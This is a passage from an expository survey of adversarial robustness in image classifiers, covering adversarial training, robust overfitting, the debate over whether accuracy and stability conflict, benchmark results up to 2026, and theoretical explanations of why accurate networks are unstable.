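Each step computes the slope of the loss for every pixel and moves the pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel beyond the limit to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel's original grey level is 100, the limit is 8 levels, $\alpha$ is 2 and the random start is 105. If a higher value raises the loss, the pixel moves to 107, then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the slope later changes sign, the pixel can move back down. The fast gradient sign method cannot make such corrections because it uses only the slopes at the original image.

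The training program then changes the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image alone, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had counted the losses on the original and perturbed images equally. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps for each search, so each change to the weights took eight backward passes instead of one.

The loss has many local maxima around an image, so a search for the worst perturbation could stop at a weak one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final perturbations were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would find much worse perturbations, though they could not rule out isolated ones.

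The method for updating the weights relied on Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. For sufficiently smooth functions, the slope of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Networks with rectified linear units do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

Network size also affected whether adversarial training worked. Some small networks could learn to classify ordinary images accurately, but when trained against PGD they assigned every image to the same class. Separating the whole boxes of perturbed images around the training images may require a much more complicated boundary than separating the training images alone. The choice of attack during training also mattered, because networks trained on the fast gradient sign method with large perturbation limits overfitted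 to its perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

The best networks of 2017 gave the following accuracies. The attacks had full access to the weights.

| Test images | MNIST digits, limit 0.3 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack reported | 89.3% | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, the same digit network classified 99.2% of unaltered images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, the larger network used in these experiments could reach 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so making it robust lowered its accuracy on those images by about eight percentage points.

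The digit network's accuracy was 89.3% under an attack with 100 steps and 20 random starts, but 93.2% under one with 40 steps and a single start. A weak attack can overstate robustness by much more if a defence hides useful gradients without removing the misclassified neighbours, a failure called gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recounts how this problem led Croce and Hein to develop AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks against which many defences scored much worse. In Durgule's own experiments on small pictures of clothing, the average path of the loss during an attack looked similar for networks with substantially different robust accuracies, so measuring robustness still required counting the errors.

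### Why stability can need more examples

Mądry and colleagues' method could make a network stable around its CIFAR-10 training images without making it equally stable around new ones. In an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, a network under attack correctly classified essentially all its training images but only 47% of test images. It correctly classified about 87% of unaltered test images, so most of its errors on attacked test images came from instability.

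They used a simple model to show that a lack of data can cause this. Each example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ of +1 or −1, drawn from a Gaussian centred on $\theta$ if the label is +1 and on $-\theta$ if it is −1. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise in each entry has standard deviation $\sigma$, which can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner trains on one labelled example by setting its weights to $w=yx$, then classifies a new example $x'$ by the sign of $w\cdot x'$.

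With $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and every entry of $\theta$ equal to +1 or −1, the weights are mostly noise. But the noise in a new example is unrelated to the noise in the weights, so most of the noise cancels in the dot product. The score favours the correct class by 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier gets fewer than one in 10,000 new examples wrong.

An attacker who knows the weights can align a perturbation with both the signal and the noise in them. The average size of a weight is about 4.1, so changing every input entry by 0.25 can lower the correct class's lead by about 10,200, which is enough to make the classifier wrong on about half of new examples. If the learner averages four examples, the noise in the weights halves, the same perturbation lowers the lead by about 5,400, and the robust error falls below 0.1%.

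Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for perturbations between about $d^{-1/4}/4$ and $1/4$, averaging succeeds once the number of examples reaches a constant times

$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a hundredfold increase in dimension therefore requires ten times as many examples for stability, while one example is still enough for accuracy. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If the number of examples is smaller than this by a factor of about $\log d$, the expected robust error is close to one half, however much computation the algorithm uses.

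The proof shows how an attacker can make the two classes look the same. After a few noisy examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is a vector $\bar z$ with small entries. Given only those examples, the learner should expect new positive examples to be scattered around $\bar z$ and new negative ones around $-\bar z$. The attacker may change each entry of an example by at most $\varepsilon$. If no entry of $\bar z$ exceeds this limit, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from positive examples and add it to negative ones. Both classes are then centred on zero, and no classifier can separate them. The same shift works against every classifier trained on those examples, so adversarial examples in this model also transfer between classifiers. With more data, the entries of $\bar z$ grow towards those of $\theta$ and eventually exceed $\varepsilon$.

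The amount of extra data needed for stability also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every entry is +1 or −1. A classifier can replace each positive number with +1 and every other number with −1, which removes any perturbation smaller than 1. One example is then enough for stability as well as accuracy. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to an ordinary digit network gave it close to the best published robustness to perturbations of up to 0.1. The layer made no significant difference on the photographs in CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' success with digits was therefore poor evidence that similar success with photographs would soon follow.

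Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on different numbers of real images. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with significantly fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

Training for too long can also damage stability. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust error throughout. On test images, it fell to 43.2% soon after the first planned reduction in the size of the weight changes, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting.

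They found the effect on four image datasets, with limits on either the L-infinity or the L2 size of the perturbation. The largest L-infinity effect was on ImageNet, where continuing to train a published network raised its robust error from 62.7% to 85.5%. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, practitioners often train for as long as they can, because test performance usually keeps improving or at least does not suffer much.

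With early stopping, the 2017 method reached a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method that balances accuracy against stability, on the same network design and attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from stopping at a good moment. Rice and colleagues had used the test set to choose when to stop, which can make the error look lower than it is, but setting aside 1,000 training images worked almost as well. On a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, against 46.7% with the test set.

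The number of weights does not explain the overfitting. Wider networks generally had lower robust error, both at their best and at the end of training, but their final error was still higher than their best. Networks trained to the end with penalties on the weights, or with several ways of varying the training images, did no better than networks stopped early. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which lowered the smaller network's robust error to 40.2%. This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' conclusion that stability needs more data.

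In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that networks can fit training images even when the labels are random. A network cannot predict random labels for new images, so the ability to fit the training data does not explain why networks trained on real labels do well on test images. This puzzle is about average-case generalisation rather than stability, because the result does not depend on whether networks give the same answer to an image and its close neighbours.

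### Whether accuracy and stability conflict

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to improve both accuracy and stability on digits, so the method could have been useful even to people who did not expect attacks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the gain in accuracy depended on the amount of training data. With few training images, especially of digits, adversarial training could make a network more accurate on unaltered test images. With more images the gain shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy.

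They argued that this loss of accuracy might be unavoidable, using a task in which the most accurate possible classifier is unstable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small and positive.

With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, each of the further features is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of these features by 0.06 can change its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the sign of the average then gives the wrong label equally often. The same shift cannot reverse the sign of the first feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the first feature is therefore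 95% accurate and stable, while one that uses the others is about 99.9% accurate but very unstable.

No classifier can avoid the conflict in this task. After the attack, 95% of examples have a correct first feature and further features typical of the other class. They look exactly like unaltered examples of that other class whose first feature is wrong, which make up 5% of ordinary data. A classifier that labels the attacked examples correctly must therefore mislabel the unaltered ones that look the same. The attacked examples are 19 times as common, so a classifier with an ordinary error of $\Delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\Delta$. This limit is 19% for a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy and 76% for one with 96%.

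More data does not resolve the conflict between accuracy and stability here, because the distribution itself causes it. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, by contrast, an accurate and stable classifier exists but is hard to learn.

The networks in use at the time seemed to fit the argument that accuracy and stability conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones. It suggested that greater sensitivity might help a network tell apart similar classes, such as dog breeds, but also make it easier to fool. However, a pattern across existing networks cannot show that every accurate network has to be unstable.

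Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether classes of real images overlap like the two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task. In that task, a small shift can make an example of one class look like the other, which makes the conflict between accuracy and robustness unavoidable. If images of different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the regions within $\varepsilon$ of each class do not overlap, and a classifier can assign each region its own label.

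They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

| Images | Usual limit $\varepsilon$ | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

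Every distance is more than twice the usual limit. For SVHN, the distance between training images excludes three examples that were either extremely noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of ImageNet's classes, also had a few such exceptions.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and stable when the classes are separated. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and let the classifier choose the class with the nearest member. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same. If all CIFAR-10 images were as far apart as the training images, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on perturbation size. Dividing the distances by $r$ gives scores with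 a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$, so an accurate classifier can also vary gradually near the data.

This classifier requires every possible image of each class, not just those in the training set. A new photograph of a dog may be far from every training photograph of a cat but even further from every training photograph of a dog. The measured distances are therefore evidence that a suitable classifier exists, but they do not show how to learn one from the available images. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the full distribution might contain closer pairs, but reasoned that such pairs had to be rare, since almost none appeared in the data.

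Yang and colleagues blamed the loss of accuracy on existing training methods and concluded that stability and accuracy were not inherently in conflict. The methods that gave the most stable networks also left large gaps between performance on training and test images. Adding dropout to two of these methods narrowed the gaps and improved both ordinary and robust test accuracy.

Their measurements are good evidence that overlapping classes do not force a conflict between accuracy and stability on these image collections at the usual perturbation limits. But Tsipras and colleagues had also made a weaker claim, which the measurements do not refute. Even if a perfect classifier exists, a network may get some of its accuracy from patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, and it will lose that accuracy if training prevents it from using them. Whether the network can make up the loss depends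 on the data and the training method.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks using results from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The highest robust accuracy it reports on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 is 75.28%, from a network with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. Sajjad Amini and colleagues produced this network in 2024 with a method called MeanSparse, and their networks also led the study's other three categories.

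| Images and limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The ranking has no entries newer than 2024, so someone may have published a better result elsewhere. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first on CIFAR-10.

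Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the L-infinity limit of 8/255 has risen by nearly 30 percentage points from 45.8% in 2017, even though it is now measured with AutoAttack, a more demanding test than the PGD attack used then. The leading network still classifies about 18% of test images correctly when unaltered but wrongly after a permitted perturbation. The true share may be higher, because AutoAttack does not prove that the remaining images are stable.

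Robust networks are still usually less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, but the gap has shrunk. Bunzel compared the robust networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar design. With a limit of 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the average difference was 8.5 points. A few robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points.

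These averages are approximate, because about half of the comparisons were between related designs rather than identical ones, and the ordinary accuracies came from publications with different training procedures. They show that the usual methods still lose accuracy in exchange for stability, as both sides of the dispute would expect, but not whether a better method or more data would prevent the loss.

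## Explanations of why accurate networks are unstable, 2018 to 2026

By 2018, researchers could measure instability and reduce it through training, but they disagreed about its cause. The linear account of 2014 did not explain why training leaves adversarial examples so close to real images. Researchers later looked for the cause in the geometry of high-dimensional data, the patterns that make networks accurate, the networks' size and training, and the way hidden units represent features.

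### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task simple enough to show where the errors lie. Each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to decide which sphere the point is on. Only the distance from the centre matters, so a perfect classifier exists, and a boundary halfway between the spheres would tolerate any perturbation shorter than 0.15.

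Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, so its error rate on either sphere is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. They then searched the inner sphere for errors using projected gradient descent, returning to the sphere after every step so that the correct answer could not change. The errors they found were on average 0.18 from the random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

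Part of the reason is that a random point on a sphere in $n$ dimensions has coordinates of typical size $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.045 for $n=500$. Almost the whole surface therefore lies close to any "equator". Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong and its errors are as far as possible from the other points. They then form a cap around one pole, and to cover 1% of the surface, the cap has to extend to within about 0.10 of the equator. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order

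$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a Gaussian lies. In 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million. Making errors 10,000 times rarer therefore only doubles the distance.

They trained 60 networks, using three designs and five amounts of training data. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to this limit, so the networks' errors on this task were about as far away as their accuracy allowed. It remained unclear why the networks made any errors at all.

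Part of the explanation came from a simpler network whose hidden units square their inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient per dimension, and the network classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. Training on unlimited fresh data brought them all into this range. With a million examples, 325 were outside it, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$, because the effects of coefficients that were too high and too low cancelled out at almost every point. When the researchers started training from a perfect solution, the average loss fell while the worst loss rose, and errors appeared within 1,000 steps.

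Gilmer and colleagues also found the main objection to applying the theorem to images. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A low error rate on MNIST therefore does not require errors to be as close to the digits as this network's were. Adversarial training had also increased stability without reducing test error. On the spheres, the theorem rules this out for networks already at the limit.

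*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that works on the spheres. Two points on the inner sphere are typically $\sqrt2$ apart, and the method links any points closer together than a threshold slightly above that distance. Inner points then form one large connected group while outer points remain isolated, and a small perturbation rarely changes this. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails on this task because points on the outer sphere are usually closer to inner points than to one another.

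### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked when every classifier must have adversarial examples. They used an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that gives the minimum amount of space close to a set of a given size. In 500 dimensions, at least 94% of a sphere lies within 0.1 of any set that covers half of it.

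For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. Let $U$ be the highest density of the class's real images, relative to images with completely random pixels. The probability that a random image of this class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of an image that the classifier puts in another class is at least

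$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the class's images were spread evenly over all possible images, $U$ would be 1, and for $\varepsilon=1$ the probability would be at least 99.97%. But real images are highly concentrated. If a class of digit images evenly filled a cube half as wide as the full range in each of the 784 pixels, $U$ would be $2^{784}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 9.3, nearly six times the 1.62 that fooled Szegedy and colleagues' small network. Real digit images are much more concentrated than this cube.

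Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged this way out and others. For instance, a classifier could answer "don't know" for most of the space, although an attacker could then push real images into that region. Adversarial examples might also exist but be too hard to compute.

The theorem also counts any change in the classifier's answer as an adversarial example. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes this definition from those that require an actual error. If two classes together filled the cube, many images would be close to the true border, and even a perfect classifier would have "adversarial examples" there. The theorem would then describe a failure of target smoothness. Gilmer and colleagues' result avoids this problem because it counts only actual errors.

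Like Tanay and Griffin, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to test whether high dimension itself makes networks unstable. They proved that doubling the width of the images doubles the L2 perturbation at which adversarial examples become unavoidable, which is the same change per pixel. Adversarially trained networks followed this prediction. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so their extra weakness came from training rather than dimension.

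Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 colour values. Networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. They attributed the difference to the greater variety of the photographs and concluded that the data distribution mattered more than the number of dimensions. But nobody can calculate $U$ for real photographs, so the comparison does not show how much of the instability is unavoidable. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

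### Learning from the perturbations

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes, so adversarial examples are not just accidental errors. On this account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct answer on new images, but a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so networks learn them along with the patterns people use.

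As Goh (2019) explains in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature as a function $f$ from an input to a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For labels $y$ of +1 and −1, its usefulness and its usefulness under attack are

$$\mathbb E\,[\,y f(x)\,],\qquad \mathbb E\Bigl[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Bigr].$$

In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, the average of the 10,000 weak features has a usefulness of about 0.95, which the attack described earlier lowers to about −0.95.

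To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a normally trained network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. In one version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so every altered dog was labelled "cat" and every altered cat was labelled "bird". People would consider every label in this training set wrong.

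They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It classified 44% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whereas guessing would give 10%. If the network had learned only from what people can see, it would have called ordinary dogs cats and scored close to zero. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target classes. This would also explain transfer, since different networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same patterns.

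A possible flaw is that the perturbations also contained faint traces of stable, visible features. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh estimated that these features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with randomly chosen labels. He found no evidence of such an effect when the labels shifted consistently, so the 44% result is harder to dismiss.

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images derived from a robust network's representations. According to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, these networks seemed to inherit some of its robustness. This suggests that changing the data can make ordinarily trained networks more stable, but the effect is limited. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of only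 2.0% from ordinary training on such data at a limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% from adversarial training.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) gave the strongest counterexample. He found perturbations that fooled one network but did not change the answers of other, similarly trained networks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new network did not learn to classify ordinary images.

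He also constructed an artificial task in which no feature was both predictive and unstable, and ordinary training still produced a very unstable network. Some adversarial examples therefore come from quirks of one network rather than patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that add or remove predictive features.

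Nakkiran's result does not undermine the 44% figure, because he had to search specifically for perturbations that other networks ignored, while standard attacks evidently find many that carry useful patterns. Together, the experiments show that some adversarial examples come from predictive features and some do not, but they do not establish how common each kind is around a typical photograph.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

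Another possibility is that networks are too small to be smooth. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved what they called a universal law of robustness. Suppose a network with $p$ adjustable parameters fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

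The proof assumes the inputs are distributed so that any smooth function stays close to its average at most points. This holds for points spread evenly over a sphere, for Gaussian data, and for suitable mixtures of such distributions. To fit random noise in the labels, a function has to depart from its average at many training points, in the direction set by each label. For one fixed function, the chance of this is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters of limited size can represent only about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the noise only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula.

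Fitting $n$ labels takes only about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $d$ times as many, where $d$ is the input dimension. With MNIST's 60,000 images and 784 pixels, a network with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28, and lowering that bound to 1 would take about 47 million parameters. These figures are only illustrative, because the theorem ignores constants and real digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. But the result fits the observation that some small networks could classify digits accurately after ordinary training but learned nothing under adversarial training.

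The law sets a necessary condition and does not explain why any particular network is unstable. A network with enough parameters may still learn a steep function. Adversarial training shows this, since it can greatly change a network's robust error without changing its number of parameters. The law also does not apply if the labels contain no noise or the network does not fit that noise.

### What gradient training selects

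Even when a stable network of the right size exists, training may produce an unstable one. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) credits Gal Vardi and colleagues, and later Melamed and colleagues, with proving that trained networks with one hidden layer have adversarial examples.

Vardi and colleagues' 2022 proof covers networks of rectified linear units trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a standard classification loss. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly with a low enough loss, further training moves it towards a solution that fits them with small weights. The proof assumes that the training inputs have length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and are nearly at right angles to one another. If the inputs are random, this limits their number to roughly $\sqrt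 d$.

A small example shows why this preference can cause instability. Suppose there are 100 training inputs at right angles to one another in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100, with 50 in each class. The network has one hidden unit per input, which outputs 1 for that input and 0 for the other 99. It adds up the outputs of each class's units and chooses the class with the larger total. If one input is moved slightly away from every training example of its own class and slightly towards every example of the other, its own unit still responds strongly, but the 50 units of the other class each respond weakly. A perturbation of length 20 is enough for their total to exceed the output of the input's own unit. With 1,000 training inputs, a length of about 6 is enough.

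A stable alternative uses the same number of units but gives each one a threshold, so that the unit ignores any input less than halfway to its full response. No perturbation shorter than 50 can then change the answer. But the thresholds require larger weights, and gradient training tends to produce small ones. Vardi and colleagues proved that all the solutions training can approach in their setting are unstable. With $m$ training examples divided fairly evenly between the classes, a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$ is enough to change the answer, while a stable network can withstand one of length proportional to $\sqrt d$.

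In 2023, Spencer Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended the argument to clustered data, with cluster centres nearly at right angles to each other. Each cluster can contain many training examples, and the trained network also classifies new examples accurately. It is still unstable, although a stable network that fits the data exists. Of these proofs, this one comes closest to the situation of 2013, because the same training process provably produces both high test accuracy and adversarial examples.

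Neither theorem covers AlexNet, because photographs of different objects are not nearly at right angles and practical networks have many layers. *Feature Purification* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in a different artificial setting. It proves that ordinary training there produces features that generalise but are unstable, so too little data cannot be the cause of the instability. Adversarial training can make the same features stable.

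Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, also blamed the training method, in this case training all layers together by back-propagation. They trained each layer separately to keep examples of the same class close together and different classes apart. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, their networks withstood noise and the fast gradient sign method better than a network trained by back-propagation. The evidence is weak because the fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack, and testing with such attacks often makes a network look more stable than it is.

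### More features than dimensions

One explanation comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. Researchers in this field often assume that each feature, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction in the space of a hidden layer's activity. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but if most features are absent from most inputs, it can represent many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this arrangement, called superposition, might cause adversarial examples.

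Suppose a layer with 20 units represents 100 features, with directions spread as evenly as possible. Each direction then overlaps with every other by about 0.2. On ordinary inputs, few features are active, so the interference is small. But an attacker targeting one feature can change the other 99 by 0.05 each, choosing the signs so that the effects add up. Each change contributes only 0.01 to the target feature, but together they contribute about 1, as much as if that feature were fully present. A perturbation of the same Euclidean length applied to the target feature alone would change it by only 0.5.

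Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units, then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data in which features were present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. The exception was around the point where features paired up in opposite directions, which temporarily made the networks more stable.

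Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment and applied adversarial training, which reduced the number of features the networks represented per dimension. This is the best evidence that superposition and instability are causally connected. However, some of the adversarially trained networks were more stable than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggested that the arrangement of the overlaps between features matters as well as their number.

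For real images, they used versions of ResNet18, a standard network for ImageNet, that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations of different sizes. Superposition cannot be measured directly in such a network, so they instead trained sparse autoencoders, which approximately reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks. In a separate test, a multi-step attack increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack left it almost unchanged at 128.

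Gorton and Lewis interpreted the better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another cause. But adversarial training might make a network discard details of the image, which would make its activity easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. Gorton and Lewis acknowledged that they could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not say how much of its instability superposition causes.

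### Classes that fill image space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, returned to a geometric explanation but measured the networks instead of the data. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with at least 90% confidence. They argued that if this set extends in nearly every direction of image space, every image will be close to it.

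To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough, much as earlier researchers had done in network inversion. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\bigl(\sum_j\lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of their main directions. If two directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 2. If the two variances are 9 and 1, it is about 1.2.

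| Network | Image values | Dimensions of a class's real images | Dimensions of images the network accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |

CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, gave the same results for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues called the difference between networks and people exponential misalignment, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

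If this explanation is right, more robust networks should accept images in fewer dimensions. This held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, although none had been trained for it. The images accepted by the most robust network still occupied about 250 dimensions. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, some samples were recognisable, and these came from the classes with the fewest dimensions, such as deer (80) and dogs (133). Samples from classes with many dimensions looked like noise.

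The correlation does not show that high dimension causes instability. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the images accepted as frogs still occupied 3,016 dimensions, hardly fewer than in a network with no robust accuracy. A network can therefore be much more stable than another without its accepted images occupying far fewer dimensions.

Another reason for caution is that the samples were made from random noise, which already varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network needs only small changes to accept noise images as cats, the resulting samples will still be mostly noise, so their measured dimension will be high. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects the distance from the noise to the set of images the network accepts as cats, and a correlation between the two is weaker evidence than it appears. Salvatore and colleagues did check that distances from noise were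 closely related to distances from real photographs.

They also derived the distance for a toy set shaped like an ellipsoid. When the ellipsoid extends in all 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel has an L2 length of at most 1.7. In this model, raising the set's dimension brings it closer to the image, but not close enough to account for adversarial examples.

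### Where the explanations overlap

Several of these explanations can be true of the same network. On the two spheres, for example, Gilmer and colleagues estimated that a classifier in 2,000 dimensions can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still err only about once in $10^{14}$ points, because the remaining 38% usually contain about 38% of a point's squared length. But if the classifier's threshold for an inner point is 50%, moving the point by 0.12 along the sphere is enough to cross that threshold. The squared length in the remaining coordinates is a predictive but unstable feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, and relying on it produces the kind of rare, nearby error that the geometric theorem describes.

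Training can lead a network to rely on such a feature even when a more stable one is available. Superposition could add to the effect by letting small changes to many features act like a large change to one. Gorton and Lewis proposed this explanation for the relabelling experiment, suggesting that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images.

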